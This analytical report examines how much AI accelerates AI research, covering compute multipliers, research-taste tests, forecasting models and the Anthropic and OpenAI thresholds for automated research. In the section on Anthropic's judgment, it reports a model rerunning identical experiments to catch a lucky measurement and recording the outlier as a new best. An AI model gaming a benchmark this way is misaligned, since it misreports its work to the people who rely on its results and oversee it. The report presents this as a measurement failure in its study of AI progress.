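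The experiments that models proposed are also a reason for some caution. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was missing from the literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. The human submissions were similar, with 72% classified as combinations and none as inventions. But the best humans measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

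#### How far the result carries over to real research

TasteVal's tasks are easier to judge than most research at an AI company, because the Researcher gets a reliable score within minutes. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring function and told the model only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x. The human baseline still had the scores, so 0.54x is a lower bound, and four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant. All of TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip, and none test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

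Other features of the test may hold the models back. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so companies could afford to spend far more on each AI attempt. Separating the Researcher from the Coder doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it played both roles.

In a side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much more between experiments, and it then needed less compute to reach the same results. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as in its normal maximum setting, although the interval runs from 0.86x to 2.18x. Its multiplier also rose steadily with effort across the lower settings. This is labour substituting for experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu tried to infer that substitution from company accounts, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn could vary the amount of thinking themselves.

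If taste works like extra compute, you can add it to the formulas by multiplying compute by a taste multiplier. With Greenblatt's exponents, a taste multiplier of 2.3 speeds up algorithmic progress by 2.3^0.45, or 1.45x. At σ = 0.5, it raises the ceiling from 2.2x to 5.1x (2.2 × 2.3). So better taste helps most in the case where faster coding helps least. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has shown that Opus 5.5 would have a 2.3x advantage over the people who currently choose experiments at Anthropic.

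### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste as separate inputs. It uses an AI system's general capability to estimate how much of a company's coding the system can do, which gives a coding uplift. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine how quickly the company gets through experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one. The result is research effort, which improves the software. Better software and more training compute then produce a more capable AI, with higher coding uplift and better taste, and the cycle repeats.

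Coding uplift matters most early. Once the company has more code than it has chips to test, further uplift adds little. After that, the pace of progress depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's abilities can take less time than the one before, even with no more compute and no better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity".

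#### The August 2026 update

The model originally predicted the automation of coding from METR's time horizons. The forecasters had to decide how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace a company's coders, and they weren't sure any particular length would be enough. In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on company revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift.

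The simplest version of the uplift method extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that coding uplift is now 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when uplift reaches about 20x. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which works out to 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

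The five-month figure comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling every two months. The forecasters adjusted it to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than the long-term trend predicted, and Kokotajlo chose a slower rate partly out of deference to colleagues. Constant exaggeration by the staff would matter less, because it would affect the level more than the trend. But if some respondents estimated how long their current tasks would take without AI, the trend may reflect changes in what they work on.

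Even a 20x speed-up in coding wouldn't produce a very large multiplier on its own. If coding was half of research work, applying Greenblatt's exponent gives about 2.3x for algorithmic progress and 1.9x for total progress. Most of the speed-up in a fast takeoff therefore has to come from research taste.

With the update, the company also has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Lifland's estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves rose by about a tenth after he saw early results from TasteVal. Kokotajlo left his unchanged because it was already higher.

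Jaffe and Sherburn put their full results into the model. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Kokotajlo's settings imply a doubling about every 8 points. With the faster rate, the probability of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent trend continues and that picking good problems, which they didn't test, improves just as fast.

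They did a similar exercise with the condition for self-sustaining acceleration from Cunningham and colleagues, who left research taste for future work. Adding taste brings the feedback above the threshold for most plausible values, but only if AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the result holds only for the upper half of those values, and it fails for all of them once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending.

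### How much uplift would double total progress?

In its system card for Mythos Preview, which reported the 4x survey result, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift is 4x, that means about 40x. Greenblatt finds this very hard to believe. By his own formula, a serial labour acceleration of about 5.3x would be enough, and he understands the AI Futures Model to require about 8x.

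You can compare the three by working out the labour exponent each one implies. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. The exponent is then log 2.5 divided by the logarithm of the required uplift. You can also keep Greenblatt's weights and ask what value of σ would give the same requirement. Both columns are arithmetic:

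| View | Uplift needed for 2x | Implied labour exponent | Or σ, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 5.3x | 0.55 | 1 |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt reads it | 8x | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic, if it means 40x | 40x | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The gap between the first two figures may come mostly from different assumptions about algorithms' share of progress, rather than about how research works. If algorithms supply half of progress instead of two thirds, they have to improve three times as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent, that requires 7.4x, which is nearly the 8x.

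Anthropic's figure is harder to explain, because an exponent of 0.25 is below the lowest that Greenblatt considers plausible. Part of the gap could come from the survey, if the 4x was a current-work speed-up. If the ratio of value to speed in METR's survey still held at such high levels, 40x would correspond to a value uplift of 19x to 27x, and the exponent would rise to about 0.3. Anthropic may also have an unpublished model, which Greenblatt asks it to publish or let outsiders review.

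The last column shows that Anthropic's claim is less extreme if labour and compute substitute poorly. With σ = 0.55, the first few doublings of labour help a lot and later ones help much less. A real 4x labour acceleration would then already make total progress about 1.5 times as fast, versus 1.3 times with a constant exponent of 0.25. So even someone who accepts the 40x needs to know which formula it is based on before using it to judge how much AI is helping now.

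#### Evidence that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. This would be expensive, but using AI agents in place of some staff would be cheaper. TasteVal's test of extra thinking is a small version of that. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

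The answers would help to estimate the exponent. With Greenblatt's 0.55, twice the labour gives 1.46x and twice the compute gives 1.37x. With 0.25, the figures are 1.19x and 1.68x, a difference large enough for managers to notice. But the answers would be little help in estimating substitution, because at σ = 0.5 twice the labour still gives 1.38x, close to Greenblatt's 1.46x. To learn about σ, you would have to ask about much larger changes. With ten times the labour, progress is 3.5 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula and only twice as fast at σ = 0.5. Few managers have seen a change that large, so their answers would be guesses.

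Budgets provide another way to estimate the labour exponent, which is the percentage by which output grows when labour grows by 1%. If a company spends its money efficiently, this exponent equals the share of its spending that goes to staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models. If the same share held for research as a whole, the exponent would be about 0.33, and doubling total progress would take an uplift of about 16x (our calculation), which is between the figures from the AI Futures Model and Anthropic.

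That is probably too high for serial labour acceleration. A company's budget reflects what it gains by hiring more people, and having the same people work faster is worth more, so the exponent for speed should be higher than a third. The share also describes only small changes around current spending, not what happens when labour becomes 40 times as productive. Companies could still improve the estimate considerably by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

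## What is held fixed: compute, staff and their growth

A developer that uses AI in its research may have better products, more customers and more money for chips as a result. It may also hire fewer people, because AI does some of the work. Anyone estimating the multiplier has to decide whether to count these changes.

The direct effect of AI is the speed-up when the developer has the same compute and staff with AI as without it. The total effect also includes any changes AI causes in compute and staff. Suppose AI makes a company's research 1.5 times as fast with its existing chips and employees. The resulting models sell better, and a year later the company can afford 30% more experiment compute and 30% more researchers than it could have without AI. In Greenblatt's formula for research output, 30% more of both makes research 1.3 times as fast. The direct effect is still 1.5x, but the total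 effect is 1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95x.

Holding compute fixed means giving both cases the same amount of compute, even if that amount grows. If a company's compute would quadruple this year with or without AI assistance, a comparison in which it quadruples in both cases still measures the direct effect.

The total effect also needs a starting date. A company that stopped using AI today would still have its chips, staff and customers, so the direct and total effects would be equal on the first day. They would diverge as the company fell behind and earned less.

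The direct effect measures how much an AI system helps with research, which is what you need to compare two systems. The total effect measures how much sooner a company will reach some level of capability because it uses AI. Forecasting models that project compute separately should use the direct effect, because using the total effect would count the extra chips twice.

### What the economic feedback loops add

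Cunningham and colleagues model both effects. Their baseline model holds compute fixed, so AI can speed up progress only through algorithms. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find better algorithms. In a fuller version, more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more compute to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers. Economic growth also generates more training data.

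"Output" in this model can mean either the whole economy's output or a single company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues consider the company version "self-evidently already occurring", since an AI company that earns more can buy more chips. The evidence for the whole-economy version is much weaker. They cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

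To find out whether progress would keep accelerating, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add the strengths together. Acceleration sustains itself if

algorithms loop + training compute and data loop + research compute loop > 1

With compute fixed, only the algorithms loop remains. They estimate a 9% productivity gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 15% is needed, so the loop's strength is about 0.6 (9 / 15).

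They haven't estimated the economic loops, which would require five more elasticities, but figures from elsewhere in the literature give a rough idea of one of them, the loop through training compute. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading AI company's revenue has grown 10x for every 15 points on the index. Doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which at that rate would also double revenue (10^(4.5/15) = 2.0). If spending on training compute keeps pace with revenue, this loop has a strength of about 1 on its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite slower revenue growth for AI companies in general, around 3x a year. If the index rises 15 points in that year, doubling training compute raises revenue by only 39%, and the loop's strength is about 0.5.

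Even the lower figure brings the sum to about 1.1, before counting data or research compute. So an acceleration that the direct effect can't sustain might be sustainable once revenue is included. I don't put much weight on this arithmetic, because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Companies also earned more by giving a larger share of their compute to customers, and much of what they spend comes from investors. The 9% is probably too high as well.

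Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration partly because these loops are slower. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, whereas more chips require factories, power and buildings. The researchers also cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The direct effect should therefore account for most of what AI assistance does over a few months, but less of what it does over several years.

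### AI 2027's reference company

Kokotajlo and Lifland want to measure the direct effect on algorithmic progress, so they allow almost no growth in compute in either case. A project may increase its computing power by perhaps 1%, and the size of its largest training run by a total of 1%, and only to experiment with improved algorithms. Without this limit, a project could train a much larger model and count the gain as a speed-up from AI. They concede that the restriction may be a bit too harsh and hard to apply cleanly.

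For staff in the without-AI case, Kokotajlo and Lifland use a projection for OpenBrain, the fictional company in their scenario, rather than the developer's actual headcount. Every developer's multiplier assumes the researchers and compute that OpenBrain would have if past growth had continued and AI had not begun to automate research. The with-AI case starts from the same projection and adds the developer's own latest AI.

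The result describes an AI system more than a company. For example, if an AI does as much work as 3,000 researchers and experiment compute is unchanged, the labour^0.55 term in Greenblatt's formula gives a multiplier of 4.6x for a company with 200 researchers, 2.1x for one with 1,000 and 1.3x for one with 5,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule gives all three companies 2.1x if OpenBrain is projected to have 1,000 researchers.

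They explain the choice in a footnote. Once AI is far better than people at research, the multiplier becomes very sensitive to how many people the without-AI case includes and how good they are, so it could change a lot without any change in the AI. For example, if a company laid off employees it no longer needed, its multiplier would "shoot up".

They have the same worry about compute, because they expect AI to make better use of large amounts of it than people would. The formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 shows one way this could happen. If AI makes labour four times as productive, the multiplier is 1.7x. Doubling experiment compute both with and without AI raises the multiplier to 2.1x, because the extra labour has more experiments to work on. A company could therefore raise its multiplier by buying more chips, without improving its AI.

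Kokotajlo and Lifland also use projected headcounts to define their milestones. They define a superhuman coder as an AI that matches the best human coder, and they require 30 copies of it per researcher. They count the researchers the company would have had under 2025 projections, because otherwise a company could get closer to the milestone by firing people.

They call the reference company "the least bad solution we've found" and admit that their clarifications, including this one, seem inelegant. Their main concern is that using a reference company makes the multiplier less relevant to any particular company's situation.

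Nobody can observe the reference company either, so its size depends on how you extend the trend. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year. A company with 1,000 researchers would have 4,000 after two years at the lower rate and 9,000 at the higher one. An AI that does the work of 12,000 researchers would have a multiplier of 2.1x with the smaller reference staff and 1.6x with the larger.

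### How layoffs can raise the multiplier

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and AI adds the equivalent of 3,000 more. Labour is four times what it would be without AI, so with unchanged compute the multiplier is 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. If the company then dismisses half its researchers, it has 500 people and the same AI, equivalent to 3,500 researchers in total.

With 500 people instead of the original 1,000, the company's research slows by about 7%. But without AI, 500 people would be much slower than 1,000, so the multiplier measured against the company's own staff rises to 7^0.55, or 2.9x. Measured against the original 1,000 people working without AI, the multiplier is 3.5^0.55, or 2.0x, so it falls along with the actual pace of research. AI 2027's rule uses the reference staff, here 1,000, both with and without AI, so the multiplier stays at 2.1x.

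The table extends the illustration to other staffing decisions:

| Researchers after the change | Own staff in both cases | Actual company compared with 1,000 people without AI | 1,000 people in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.7x | 2.4x | 2.1x |
| 1,000 | 2.1x | 2.1x | 2.1x |
| 500 | 2.9x | 2.0x | 2.1x |
| 100 | 6.6x | 1.9x | 2.1x |
| 0 | infinite | 1.8x | 2.1x |

The third column is the total effect of AI if AI caused the change in staff. If the company would have dismissed those people anyway, the column mixes AI's help with the effect of an unrelated decision. The last column measures only AI's help, so it never changes and would not show the slowdown.

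The first row is closer to what AI companies have been doing. Hiring makes the company faster but lowers the multiplier measured against its own staff, so someone tracking that number might conclude that AI was becoming less useful.

These figures are calculated as if parallel help were worth as much as serial help. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson and Houlden's study, uses assumptions that imply an exponent of only about 0.3 for headcount. With that exponent, the multiplier measured against the company's own staff would still rise after the layoffs, though only from 1.5x to 1.8x.

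A bigger assumption is that AI adds a fixed amount of labour however many people work alongside it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a model that took about 15 hours to build and write up, makes a different assumption. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, and no task can make up for a shortage of another. If AI automates a fraction f of the tasks and does them much faster than people could, Amdahl's law gives a labour speed-up of

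1 / (1 − f)

When AI can do three quarters of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining quarter and get through the work four times as fast. If the company dismisses half its staff, its labour halves both with and without AI. So the multiplier, measured against the remaining staff working without AI, stays at 2.1x, but the actual pace of research falls by about a third.

So layoffs inflate the multiplier only to the extent that AI can work without people. Current tools probably fit METR's description better, since people still set the direction and check the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland designed their rule mainly for later systems that could replace researchers altogether. For a company today, the more serious danger may be that layoffs slow its research considerably while a multiplier measured against its own staff stays the same.

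### Gross and net of the compute that AI uses

AI agents run on chips that the company could have used for experiments. A gross multiplier accounts for the labour the agents add but not the compute they use, whereas a net multiplier accounts for both.

In the illustration, suppose the equivalent of 3,000 researchers uses 20% of the compute that would otherwise go to experiments. Greenblatt's formula gives compute an exponent of 0.45, so losing 20% of the compute multiplies the pace by 0.8^0.45, or about 0.90. This reduces the multiplier from 2.14x gross to about 1.94x net.

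Agents take compute away from experiments even if the company buys extra chips to run them, because without AI it could have used those chips for experiments. If it buys 25% more chips and uses them all for agents, its experiments have as much compute as before, but 20% less than they could have had without AI. A comparison that holds total compute equal with and without AI has to include that loss.

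The gap between gross and net grows as the company runs more agents. In this continuation of the illustration, the agents' output is proportional to the compute they get:

| Share of compute used by agents | Researchers' worth of labour added | Gross multiplier | Net multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 750 | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 20% | 3,000 | 2.1x | 1.9x |
| 50% | 7,500 | 3.2x | 2.4x |
| 80% | 12,000 | 4.1x | 2.0x |

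The net multiplier peaks when agents use about half the compute. The gross multiplier keeps rising as their share grows, so a company that tried to maximise it would give all its chips to agents and have none left for experiments.

Staff surveys tend to produce gross figures, because an engineer who estimates her own productivity has little reason to think about the experiments that someone else could not run. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition implies a net figure, since both cases have the same compute supply and the agents have to run on it. They expect agents to use about 5% of a company's compute around the time it develops a superhuman coder, and taking that compute away from experiments would slow progress by only about 2%.

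The actual share could be larger. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't have been more than 1% at the start of that period, or it would now exceed 100%. If it was 0.1%, agents would now use 10% of research compute, which would lower the multiplier by about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, so outsiders can't confidently convert a gross multiplier into a net one.

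### Constant or growing compute after full automation

Two models connected with Forethought show how much a forecast can depend on its assumptions about compute. Forethought's 2025 study holds compute constant from the moment AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. In the model, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. After that, the pace depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

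The study measures this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Forethought starts with an estimate from computer vision and raises it to about 4 to include more capable models and improvements made after pre-training. It then lowers r to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for easy discoveries on ever larger hardware. Allowing for software getting closer to its limits brings the median to 1.2.

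Without the two reductions for constant compute, the same method would give about 2.8 (arithmetic). That would be too high for a world where compute kept growing at its old rate, because AI labour would grow much faster than compute. The right value for that world should lie between 1.2 and 2.8, so assuming constant compute makes an acceleration look less likely.

Forethought estimates a roughly 60% chance that software progress alone would fit at least three years of overall AI progress into one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would fit in at least ten. Forethought assumes that software supplied only half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. It calls the constant-compute assumption conservative. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, that growth would add about half a year of progress in that year, even before the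 company used any new chips for research.

Forethought holds compute constant after automation, but compares the resulting pace of progress with the pace in an earlier period when compute and staff were both growing. The comparison therefore doesn't quite isolate the direct effect of automation. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead restrict compute growth equally in both of the cases they compare.

In one variant of the study, the speed-up builds over five years as compute grows 4,096-fold. The probability of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from 17% to 32%, while the probability of fitting three years into one rises only from 56% to 59%. You can't attribute the increase to compute, because Forethought also raised r and moved the limits of software further away. It suspects these changes explain the difference.

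The calculator lets compute keep growing. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, asks how much automation would speed up progress if it did not lead to a software intelligence explosion. Training compute and the compute for running AI grow at a constant exponential rate, as they did before automation. Two things then make software progress faster:

- The research workforce grows faster. Companies currently have to hire people, but after automation, more compute means both more AI researchers and better ones.
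- Better software improves the AI researchers, who then improve the software further. If r for cognitive labour is below 1, this multiplies the pace by 1 / (1 − r).

With an r of 0.5, for example, each 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, which adds up to 2%. The feedback doubles the pace of progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Suppose that staff and compute used to grow at the same rate and contributed equally to research, and that automation doubles the growth rate of the workforce. Research inputs then grow 1.5 times as fast, and the feedback doubles that speed-up to 3x.

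Davidson's quick guesses give a 3.3x speedup in software progress. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall AI progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast.

If compute were constant and r were below 1, the initial speed-up would fade. Forethought's median estimate of that speed-up is 8, and it assumes that software used to double every three months. With an r of 0.5, each doubling would take about 1.23 times as long as the one before. After ten doublings, or about 11 months, progress would be back to its old pace and still slowing. This calculation ignores any further fall in r. In Davidson's calculator, growing compute keeps progress faster than before for as long as compute keeps growing.

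This also explains why 8x and 3.3x don't contradict each other. The 8x is the jump when a company suddenly gets 900 times as much research labour. The calculator's 3.3x leaves out that jump and measures the faster growth that continues after it.

The AI Futures Project's model also lets compute grow, but takes the trends in compute and staff as inputs. It doesn't include AI speeding up chip research or production. One of the project's forecasters thinks that if it did, AI would be quite unlikely to take more than five years to go from fully automating coding to matching top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

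## Observed acceleration and the part owed to AI

Some definitions compare today's pace of progress with the pace in a past period, rather than with what it would be today without AI. METR did this when it asked forecasters about a tripling relative to 2018–2024. Researchers can at least try to measure a past pace, but hiring, new chips and harder problems would have changed the pace since then even without AI.

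Write g_past for the pace in the earlier period, and suppose AI played no part in research then. The two comparisons are related by

g1 / g_past = (g1 / g0) × (g0 / g_past)

The left side is the observed acceleration. On the right, g1 / g0 is the multiplier M, and g0 / g_past is the factor by which the pace would have changed without AI. To get M from a historical comparison, you divide the observed acceleration by that factor.

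If a company's pace has stayed flat but would have fallen to 0.7 of its old level without AI, its M is 1 / 0.7 = 1.43. If another company has doubled its pace, and hiring and compute alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast, its M is 2 / 1.6 = 1.25. AI helped the first company more, even though only the second sped up, so the trends alone don't show how much AI contributed.

If AI was already helping in the earlier period, the division gives the factor by which M has grown since then rather than M itself. If the second company's multiplier was 1.1 then, it would now be 1.25 × 1.1, or about 1.38.

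Expressing AI's part as a percentage of the rise is also risky, because the percentage depends on the order in which you add the causes. The second company's pace went from 1 to 2. If you add AI after the hiring and compute, it takes the pace from 1.6 to 2, which is 40% of the rise. If you add AI before them, it takes the pace from 1 to 1.25, which is 25% of the rise. AI multiplies the pace by 1.25 in both cases.

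Pauses can lower the observed pace too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that new safety requirements slow the company's model releases, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new models by six weeks. If a company that would have doubled its pace made no progress for six weeks of the year, its observed acceleration would be about 1.77x (2 × 46/52). The true loss would be smaller, since research can continue while a training run waits. M wouldn't change if the without-AI case included the same pause.

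### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview applies version 3.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under that version, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can do either of these things:

- replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost
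- dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research

In its policy as of April 2026, Anthropic uses the shorthand of compressing two years of progress into one to describe the acceleration. Later versions may differ.

The policy is about a feedback loop in which AI development speeds up AI development, and Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in that loop. A threshold based only on the company's overall pace would also trigger if Anthropic hired more people, improved its tools or bought more chips, so the policy counts only "AI-attributable acceleration", the model's own contribution to the pace. Anthropic also doesn't treat twice the headcount or twice the output per person as twice the progress. It expects that doubling the pace would take far more than either.

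The exclusion makes sense for headcount and compute, which a company could increase without AI. Tooling is harder to separate from AI's contribution, because Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If researchers work faster thanks to internal software that Claude wrote, the gain comes from both better tooling and AI.

The shorthand also doesn't specify whether the two years of progress are measured at the pace of some past period or at today's pace without AI. In the illustration where the unaided pace has fallen to 0.7 times the old pace, AI that doubles it brings the company to only 1.4 times the old pace. The company would then cross the threshold only if the comparison is with today's pace without AI. Anthropic's phrase about the model's contribution suggests that comparison, but the measurement Anthropic built compares the present with the past.

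Anthropic uses that measurement mainly to rule out an acceleration caused by AI. It argues that if capabilities aren't accelerating, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't speeding them up. A steady pace of progress could hide a doubling from AI, but only if the pace without AI had halved, which seems unlikely at a company whose staff and compute were growing quickly. The argument is weaker for smaller multipliers, since a fall in the pace without AI to 0.7 of its earlier level is enough to hide a 1.43x speedup.

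### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic measured its pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions use item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to compare people who sat different exams. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability by finding the values that best explain the scores, and it works even if some models weren't tested on every benchmark.

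Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic plotted the best score of each Claude model against time and dropped any model that didn't improve on its predecessors. It then picked a breakpoint, fitted a straight line to the scores on each side, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means a steady pace, and 2 means that points gained per year have doubled. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios from 1.86x to 4.3x.

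The range is wide partly because the later line is fitted to very few models. Suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year, and a new model arrives two months after the breakpoint with a score 5 points higher. The later slope is then 30 points a year, and the ratio is 2. If the model's true ability is 2 points lower than its score, the slope is 18 and the ratio is 1.2. With six months between the models, the same 2-point error would change the ratio by only about 0.27.

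A 2-point error is plausible because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could measure its score precisely. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It used the ones it regularly tracks, but another reasonable selection could give the model a higher or lower score.

Anthropic also tested whether the ratio held up when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it repeated the analysis as of each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in one place, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly under these tests. The evidence that the trend bent upward is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of bend, and Anthropic doesn't know whether later models will continue the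 steeper trend.

### Why Anthropic doesn't attribute the bend to AI

A slope ratio near or above 2 doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace.

Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and concluded that they had worked without significant help from the models available at the time. This is its most direct reason for crediting the advances to people rather than AI, but also the one it finds hardest to support in public, because the details of the research are sensitive. Interviews are also limited as evidence, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. AI could also have brought the advances forward indirectly, by handling other projects and leaving researchers more time for these.

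Anthropic also argues that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects how the company built that model, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. It writes that even if AI caused the bend, "the model it would implicate is not the one we are assessing."

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this argument is backward. If weaker AIs had already caused a large acceleration, you would expect a stronger one to cause an even larger one. He calls this a minor or moderate issue in the assessment. Anthropic is right that the slope can't measure what Mythos Preview itself contributes. But the timing is reassuring only if AI didn't cause the bend, and Anthropic has to rely on the interviews to show that.

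Anthropic also argues that higher staff productivity doesn't translate fully into faster progress, because testing promising ideas still takes compute. It calculates an overall multiplier below 2 from the 4x in its staff survey and its own unstated estimates of how progress responds to researchers' output. A multiplier below 2 could still explain all of a 1.86x bend, but not all of a 4.3x one. Greenblatt's much lower guess about labour uplift implies that AI made Anthropic's total progress about 1.2 times as fast in April 2026. Dividing the two bends by 1.2 leaves a factor of 1.6 to 3.6 for other causes to explain.

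When Anthropic looked into early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller or different from what people had first thought. Sometimes an apparent discovery was Mythos Preview carefully carrying out a plan that a person had written. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it followed up on claims of success and not on contributions that nobody had noticed.

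Anthropic calls the four reasons independent, but they don't all address the same question. The survey and the early claims concern how Mythos Preview affected research once it existed. They provide little evidence about whether earlier models helped cause the bend. Nearly all the evidence on that question comes from the interviews.

#### The judgment behind the decision

Anthropic based its decision less on the slope than on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgment that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The officer drew on conversations with employees and observations of their work. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspects these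 numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the question with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

Anthropic had to rely on judgment because its automated tests were no longer informative. In one test, Mythos Preview sped up a piece of chip code 399-fold, well past the 300-fold speedup that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic describes failures of a different kind. During one optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement, and recorded one such outlier as a new best.

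Anthropic considered whether narrow AI skills could double its pace of progress without replacing researchers. It thought this unlikely, because so much talent and compute already go into improving models, and it expected that skills strong enough to double the pace would be obvious. It was less confident in its overall conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

#### What outsiders could check

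METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release. In another outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find, build and test what Mythos Preview found. They noted that the task was unusually easy to verify and that the model judged its own ideas poorly.

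Tests like these show what the model can do, but not why Anthropic's pace increased. Explaining the increase would require the interviews, the internal benchmark scores and the estimates behind the multiplier of less than 2. Anthropic gave external reviewers more detail about the research advances than it published. Anyone can apply the slope-ratio method to public scores, but they will get a different number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) argues that tracking the automation of AI research inside the companies is far more reliable than inferring it from indirect signals, and recommends standard formats that companies could share.

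### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement, both relative to 2024. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. This threshold measures labour, and its baseline includes whatever AI tools the researchers had that year.

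The "Critical" level is about fully automated AI research. A model reaches it in one of two ways:

- It is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI treats as a leading indicator.
- It causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. OpenAI treats this as a lagging indicator.

OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3. The example has this step sped up to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI requires stronger security at the High level, and at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

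The model has to cause the improvement, so new chips and staff alone shouldn't be enough to reach the threshold. But the definition includes no method for separating their contribution from the model's. If the whole speed-up since 2024 counts, the multiplier needed for a fivefold rise depends on how OpenAI's pace would have changed without AI. If hiring and compute alone had doubled that pace, a multiplier of 2.5 (5 ÷ 2) would be enough. If it had fallen to 0.7 of the 2024 level, the multiplier would have to be about 7.1 (5 ÷ 0.7).

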